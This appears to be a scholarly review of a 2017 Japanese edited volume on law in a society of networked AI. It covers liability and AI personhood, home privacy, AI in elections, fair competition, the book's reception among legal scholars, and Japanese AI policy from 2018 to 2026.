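Oya calls this instrumental personhood, which the law grants because it is useful. A being has intrinsic personhood because of what it is, perhaps because it can suffer, even if the consequences are inconvenient. The 2016 argument shows that who should pay for a burn does not depend on a machine's inner life, but it leaves open whether some future machine could have rights of its own. Oya's later distinction makes that limit explicit.

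Personhood would not help the scalded guest much by itself. An AI with no money can't pay damages, so someone would have to give it assets or insurance, and a law could simply require the two companies to carry insurance instead. It would also be hard to decide what counts as one AI. Oya gives the example of car navigation units that a central system directs for the benefit of traffic as a whole. Each unit might be an individual, or all of them might be parts of one. The same question arises for a service that runs a million water heaters.

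Oya also saw a political problem with his own position. Lawyers may think of responsibility as a way to distribute losses, but the public generally believes that free individuals are responsible for what they choose to do. Victims want someone to bow and apologise, even when a company has already accepted liability. If people discovered how little the legal rules depended on their belief about free choice, they might lose trust in the law or turn against the machines. This is a good reason to be cautious about AI personhood, even if it would work in theory.

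The government has relied heavily on guidance in this area. Japan's economy ministry lists a 2025 checklist for AI contracts and guidelines for AI businesses, which it dates to 2024 (METI 2026). The government revised the guidelines in March 2026. METI (2026) also has a section on problems of proof, which could defeat Hirano's claim for recourse.

### Privacy in a connected home

The heater also collects data on when and how long people bathe, which can indicate when they are at home, how many live there and perhaps whether someone is ill. Hayashi's project sheet lists this everyday data collection by AI as one of the book's main concerns.

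Osaka University's summary of Fukuda's research separates two privacy risks. People may lose control of information they supplied while using an AI service, and an AI may use profiling to infer private facts they never supplied. Consent deals better with the first risk, because people can at least read a list of what a company collects, but can't easily agree to an inference nobody has yet thought of making. Fukuda's list also includes filter bubbles that manipulate decisions and emotions, and unfair treatment based on AI outputs that reproduce society's biases.

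In slides on information privacy in Japan, the constitutional scholar Yamamoto Tatsuhiko (山本龍彦) offers a useful way to think about consent. People could once get privacy by shutting the door of a room and, if necessary, thickening its walls. Now someone who streams a video alone in that room shares that fact with the streaming company. Yamamoto argues that complete privacy no longer exists in such a home, so privacy now depends on who people choose to share their data with and how the recipients' systems are built. A viewer might accept the streaming company but refuse its advertisers, and the company then needs safeguards to enforce that refusal. These safeguards matter at least as much as the choice, because few customers can check what happens to their data after it leaves the house.

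Kurita Masahiro (栗田昌裕) explains in *AI・機械学習と個人の権利* that Japanese law still requires developers to get a person's consent before using the most sensitive data about them to train AI. He notes that identifying everyone whose data appears in material from the open internet could be prohibitively expensive, and that constant, detailed requests could make consent a formality.

### AI in elections

Yuasa's slides list AI-assisted vote matching and malware among the topics of his chapter. A vote-matching service compares a person's answers to policy questions with the positions of parties or candidates and recommends the closest match. AI could let such a service use much more information than questionnaire answers.

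He gives several reasons for caution. Democracies came to hold that only natural persons should take part in politics, and that they should do so as equals. He argues that a democracy can't remove irrational judgments from government, even if an AI judged more rationally than people. Voters who depend on AI may also stop being active citizens. He also refers to a view dating from the French Revolution that organisations standing between citizens and the state are undemocratic, and suggests that an AI in that position could distort democracy.

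This last argument is too broad, since parties and newspapers also stand between voters and the state. A better reason to worry is that these services are networked. Critics can read a biased newspaper, but a matching service can give each user different advice in private. Malware that altered the service could shift many votes in the same direction before anyone noticed. A social network could also influence an election without changing anyone's opinion, by showing voting reminders only to people likely to support one side.

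In the slides, Yuasa also asks, without answering, whether AI might instead protect democracies from populism by making mass politics more rational. Oya's doubt about individuality also applies to any proposal to give advanced AI the vote. One vote for a whole network would give it almost no influence, while one vote per device could let a single system outvote the human population.

### Fair competition as a precondition

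Fukuda's account of network effects helps explain why the editors made fair competition a precondition. Once one company has most of the users and their data, even a better rival may be too late to enter the market.

This could happen in two ways with the water heater. First, an AI company that already runs a million heaters can learn how households use hot water in every season. A newcomer with a better method but no heaters lacks that data, so its predictions are worse and it struggles to win the customers whose data would improve them. Second, the heater's manufacturer could keep its command format secret, or let only its own AI service change the temperature. Competing services, however good, would then be useless to that heater's owners.

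Data portability could help with the first problem, and open protocols and fair patent licences with the second. But these remedies conflict with other aims of the book. A customer who moves a heater's history to a rival service also moves traces of everyone who has stayed in the house. Hirano's argument about recourse also gives the manufacturer a legitimate reason to refuse connections. If it must pay for accidents caused by an unfamiliar AI and may never recover the money, it will prefer to connect only to suppliers it trusts. A competition authority would then have to decide whether the refusal protected bathers' safety or the manufacturer's profits.

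Hayashi's project sheet leaves a competitive ecosystem as a future task and contains no test for when a company must share data or open a connection. The ministry's panel continued the work in its July 2018 report, which has a section on the ecosystems likely to form around AI networks.

Japan has since passed a law on one such bottleneck, the smartphone. Under this competition law (スマホソフトウェア競争促進法), in full effect since December 2025, the largest operating-system companies may not stop other firms' apps from using a phone's functions as well as their own apps do, or use data from rivals' apps to compete unfairly with those firms. The law doesn't cover water heaters or household robots, so a dispute over access to those would still fall under the general Antimonopoly Act.

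## Reception among Japanese legal scholars and later policy, 2018–2026

No full review of *AIがつなげる社会* has turned up, though a Japanese law journal or newspaper may have run one. Few citations are known, and in several of them contributors cite their own chapters. Two others show more about how lawyers used the book.

### A borrowed scenario and a reading list

Yokota Akemi, an administrative lawyer at Chiba University, mentions the 2017 volume in a footnote to *効率性や経済合理性を「ほどほどに」統御するための公法学* (2019), her review of *AIと憲法* ("AI and the constitution"), a 2018 collection edited by Yamamoto Tatsuhiko. Each chapter of the collection opens with an invented "risk scenario". Yokota says the collection took this method from the 2017 volume, which she misdates to 2016, and used it for a deeper analysis from the standpoint of constitutional law.

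According to Yokota, the scenario in Yamamoto's first chapter is identical to the one in his chapter for the 2017 volume, "AIと『個人の尊重』" ("AI and 'respect for the individual'"). This is the clearest known case of the book shaping later work, although Yamamoto was borrowing from himself and the ministry's study group had already written scenarios in 2016.

In the scenario, AI predicts what job applicants are like. Yokota summarises the argument that Yamamoto built on it in 2018. A system finds patterns in many people's data and applies them to one applicant, so it judges the applicant as a member of a group with shared attributes, which Yamamoto calls a segment. He divides the constitutional principle of respect for the individual into four layers: human dignity, freedom from being tied to a group, autonomy and diversity. He treats freedom from being tied to a group and autonomy as the core,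 and argues that prediction by segment conflicts with that freedom. An applicant whom the system marks down may also be rejected repeatedly without learning why, and so has nothing to contest. Yamamoto calls this condition a "virtual slum".

More data would make the predictions more accurate, but it would also make it harder for people to move past a bad record, and it might bring back discrimination over inherited traits. People who withhold their data make the data less accurate for everyone like them. In an American survey that used smartphone locations to find roads in need of repair, poor districts hardly appeared.

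Yamamoto's remedy concerns inferences, which consent rules in privacy law handle poorly. He would require consent for accurately predicting especially sensitive information, just as for collecting it, if people would probably take the prediction for fact. He draws on a 1964 Tokyo court judgment about the novel *After the Banquet*. The judgment protected people against stories that readers might take for accounts of their real private lives. The rule would work best against a company that sets out to predict illness, for example, and would be harder to apply to a system that infers illness in passing and never displays the result.

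The second citation is in a reading list by the constitutional scholar Shishido George (宍戸常寿), at the end of the first chapter of *ロボット・AIと法* ("the laws of robots and artificial intelligence"), edited by 宍戸 and 弥永 (2018). The list has five works: the ministry panels' reports of 2016 and 2017, a book on labour law, Hirano's *ロボット法* ("robot law") and *AIがつなげる社会*. Shishido singles out no chapter, so the entry shows only that he thought the book useful to a newcomer.

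### Four neighbouring books

Yokota describes 2016 to 2018 as years in which Japanese law books on AI came out one after another. Hirano's single-author *ロボット法* came from the same publisher in the same year as the 2017 volume. Its subtitle is about moving toward the coexistence of AI and humans, and its title suggests that robot law is a field in its own right. Shishido declared his own collection neutral on that question.

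That collection, Yanaga and Shishido's *Robot / AI to Ho* (2018), has contributions from 13 jurists, each starting from their own field. The chapters cover contracts, administrative regulation, robot surgery, criminal trials, intellectual property and robot weapons, among other subjects. Two contributors discuss self-driving cars, one through civil liability and the other through criminal law. Shishido recommended the book as an introduction to law for people who work on robots and as a reintroduction for lawyers.

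*AI to Shakai to Ho* (AIと社会と法), by Shishido, Oya and colleagues (2020), collects roundtables that a law magazine published over two years from spring 2018. Three of its four editors are lawyers, including Oya, who wrote on personhood in the 2017 volume. The fourth, Sato Ichiro, is a technologist who chose guests to explain the technology and its effects. The 2017 volume also included a mixed roundtable, but only as one chapter. Shishido concluded that AI affects every area of law, and that freedom and fairness must be preserved as long as AI remains a human tool.

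Unlike all four, the 2017 volume makes the connection between systems its unifying subject and takes its order of topics from a ministry's agenda. A lawyer with a client would probably get more from Yanaga and Shishido's collection, because it shows which branch of law applies to a given accident. The 2017 volume's approach is better suited to a failure that runs through several companies' systems, which a book divided by field of law can miss.

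The books also share authors. Oya and Yamamoto wrote for both the 2017 volume and Yanaga and Shishido's collection. Narihara wrote the closing commentary of *AIと憲法*, which discusses who "we" are and AI as an "other". Similar arguments in these books may therefore reflect a small circle of scholars more than the influence of any one volume.

Yokota's review also describes how people outside the circle responded to this writing. She discussed *AIと憲法* with a research group that included specialists in politics and public administration, and they were hard to persuade. Some asked whether an impersonal system might apply fixed legal criteria better than an official, since it would be impartial. Yokota answered that officials sometimes have a duty to weigh circumstances that can't be quantified. She also pointed to a double black box, in which an official may understand roughly why a system refused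 an application but still be unable to explain it to the applicant.

Others in the group objected that the book's picture of democracy, in which citizens deliberate and change their minds, was an ideal that didn't match Japan. Yokota admits this criticism troubled her most. She came to think it made constitutional argument more necessary, because the group kept returning to how people would choose to use what AI told them.

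One of Yokota's examples is an NHK programme in which the broadcaster's AI found that suicides and empty houses increase with the number of people in their forties who live alone. Arakawa ward in Tokyo then considered whether it needed to respond. Yokota suspects that people had already noticed the connection but found it distasteful to raise until they could cite the AI. The same system linked more love hotels to higher bonuses for women, which nobody could explain. If officials get used to citing AI for things they would rather not say themselves, they may act on unexplained correlations as readily as on those people had already noticed.

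She calls a short story by Hase Satoshi a first-rate risk scenario in itself. In the story, an AI that the government uses to forecast a referendum advises the prime minister to resign, and a character remarks that politicians suppress inconvenient results. The study group's scenarios mostly concerned systems that fail or do harm, but in this story the system does its job and the problem is its users.

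### Did the book explain policy more than question it?

A sceptical reader could object that a book with two editors from the ministry's own institute would naturally explain the ministry's policy more than question it. The publisher did not hide the connection, since the author's note in the National Diet Library's record gives Fukuda's former post. Hayashi's project sheet is stronger evidence for the objection, because it adopts the panels' definition of AI networking and their two classes of risk without proposing alternatives.

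Ichikawa (市川類, 2020), in *AI原則の体系化と今後のガバナンスの方向*, reports strong opposition from industry, including a leading AI start-up, while the ministry was drafting its 2017 guidelines. The book's known contributors are mostly lawyers and policy researchers, and none obviously represents those companies.

Several contributors, however, were independent-minded. In other papers, Hirano made an argument about recourse and Oya questioned what counts as one AI. Both positions are uncomfortable for a ministry that wants AI networks to grow. Yamamoto's scenario led him to propose constitutional limits on prediction.

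Closeness to the ministry does not rule out criticism either. In *ＡＩ原則は機能するか？*, published in the ministry's own journal, Shimpo Fumio (2020) asked whether AI principles work and proposed writing them into a basic law or making companies publish how they apply them. The objection therefore seems fair when applied to the book's framework and vocabulary, which came from the panels almost unchanged, but much weaker when applied to the chapters by outside scholars.

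### From principles to a statute

Ichikawa's history shows how much the ministry's thinking had changed by 2017. As far as he knows, the ministry was the first government body anywhere to call for AI principles. When it announced its first study group in January 2015, it cited forecasts that computers would surpass humans in 2045, and the group's report that June suggested drawing on Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. In 2016 the ministry chose a more practical model, the OECD's 1980 privacy guidelines, which many countries later built into their data protection laws. Ichikawa infers that the ministry expected AI principles to become law in the same way. After industry objected, the 2017 draft did not mention later regulation.

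The next step was guidance for users, which Inaba had found missing in 2017. According to the ministry's comparison table, the draft AI utilisation principles date from 17 July 2018 and the finished guidelines from 9 August 2019. The ten principles include proper use, the quality of training data, and fairness. Hatakeyama and Oiso highlight a warning that owners may grow so attached to their pet robots that they confide private matters to them. The guidelines also call for care when people connect AI to the brain or body to enhance themselves.

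The OECD adopted its AI principles on 22 May 2019, and the G20 countries agreed to nearly the same text the following month. Ichikawa traces the OECD's text partly to the ministry's active approaches. The ministry's influence began with the G7 proposal of 2016, before the book existed, and no evidence so far links the OECD's wording to the book itself.

Attention then turned from writing AI principles to applying them. Kozuka Soichiro, in *AI 原則の事業者による実施とコーポレートガバナンス*, argued that countries had nearly agreed on the content of the principles, and that copying them into a company code would achieve little. He wanted boards to treat the principles as part of corporate governance and to extend them to suppliers by contract. Contracts that required AI suppliers to keep records would also help with Hirano's problem.

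Hatakeyama and Oiso had doubts about the consensus on AI principles. They started from a Council of Europe study that had sorted the contents of 116 sets of AI principles into 11 themes and concluded that agreement on them was only apparent. They then searched the ministry's 2017 and 2019 guidelines for these themes, by keyword and by reading. The guidelines covered all of them except solidarity, a European idea that includes workers' rights and sharing the gains from AI.

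The Japanese and foreign texts differed in how they treated the themes. Many foreign texts dealt with military use and cyberwar, while the Japanese ones covered little beyond accidents and physical attacks. The ministry presented AI as good for sustainability but left out the energy it consumes. It also expected consumers to inform themselves and act, but did not mention a right to contest a decision. Hatakeyama and Oiso's method is good at showing what a text omits, but it does not show whether companies behave differently as a result.

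The ministry's panel carried out its own review in 2022. According to Hatakeyama and Oiso, the panel compared its guidelines with 67 sets of principles from 16 countries and 22 from Japanese companies and business groups. It considered whether to add diversity, sustainability, traceability and auditing, and whether to plan for pandemics and disasters. Hatakeyama and Oiso criticise the review for giving only a few examples of each point, which makes it hard to tell how common each point was abroad.

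In April 2024, the communications and economy ministries jointly issued the AI Guidelines for Business, a single document that replaced the old division between developers and users. *AI事業者ガイドライン(第1.0版)について* (飯野 2024), a presentation by an economy ministry official, begins the document's history with the 2017 draft and continues through the 2019 guidelines. The timeline lists only official texts, so it doesn't show whether any book influenced the guidelines.

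On 28 February 2025 the government submitted a bill to promote the research, development and use of AI, as 高木 (2025) noted the next day in *日本版 AI Act 法案を生成AIが盛大にディスる*. The bill became law that year. Shimpo had called for a basic law five years earlier, but this similarity is weak evidence that he influenced the bill, and weaker evidence that the book did, since he is not known to have contributed to it. The 2026 revision of the business guidelines shows that guidance remained in use alongside the statute.

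### What became of "AI networking"

The term lasted longest among those closest to its origin. In July 2022, it was still in the name of ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議 and in the title of the first chapter of that body's annual report. Fukuda was also still using it that year. Osaka University's summary of his research lists systems that become uncontrollable through interaction with others, and accidents that occur when interacting systems fail to coordinate.

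The term "AI networking" was not widely adopted. None of the Japanese documents on 飯野's timeline, including the 2024 guidelines, has it in the title. Hatakeyama and Oiso treat cooperation between AI systems as the ministry's own theme, separate from the 11 identified in the Council of Europe study. By 2019 the ministry had also shifted its emphasis toward caution, warning in the collaboration principle for users that connecting AI systems could create or amplify risks.

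Other works discuss the questions behind the term under other names. In Yanaga and Shishido's collection, Ichikawa Yoshiharu discusses cartels and asks whether the law can or should attribute an AI's conduct to people. In *AIと憲法*, Mizutani Eijiro imagines a cabinet that uses one AI to draft bills while the parties in the Diet use their own AIs to criticise them, and suggests that a constitution might then need a separation of powers between AIs.

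Fukuda's list of risks closely fits AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks and can pass work to one another. An agent that books a delivery through another company's agent depends on a system that the first agent's owner did not choose and cannot inspect. It is still unclear whether Japanese lawyers have returned to the 2017 volume's vocabulary for such cases.
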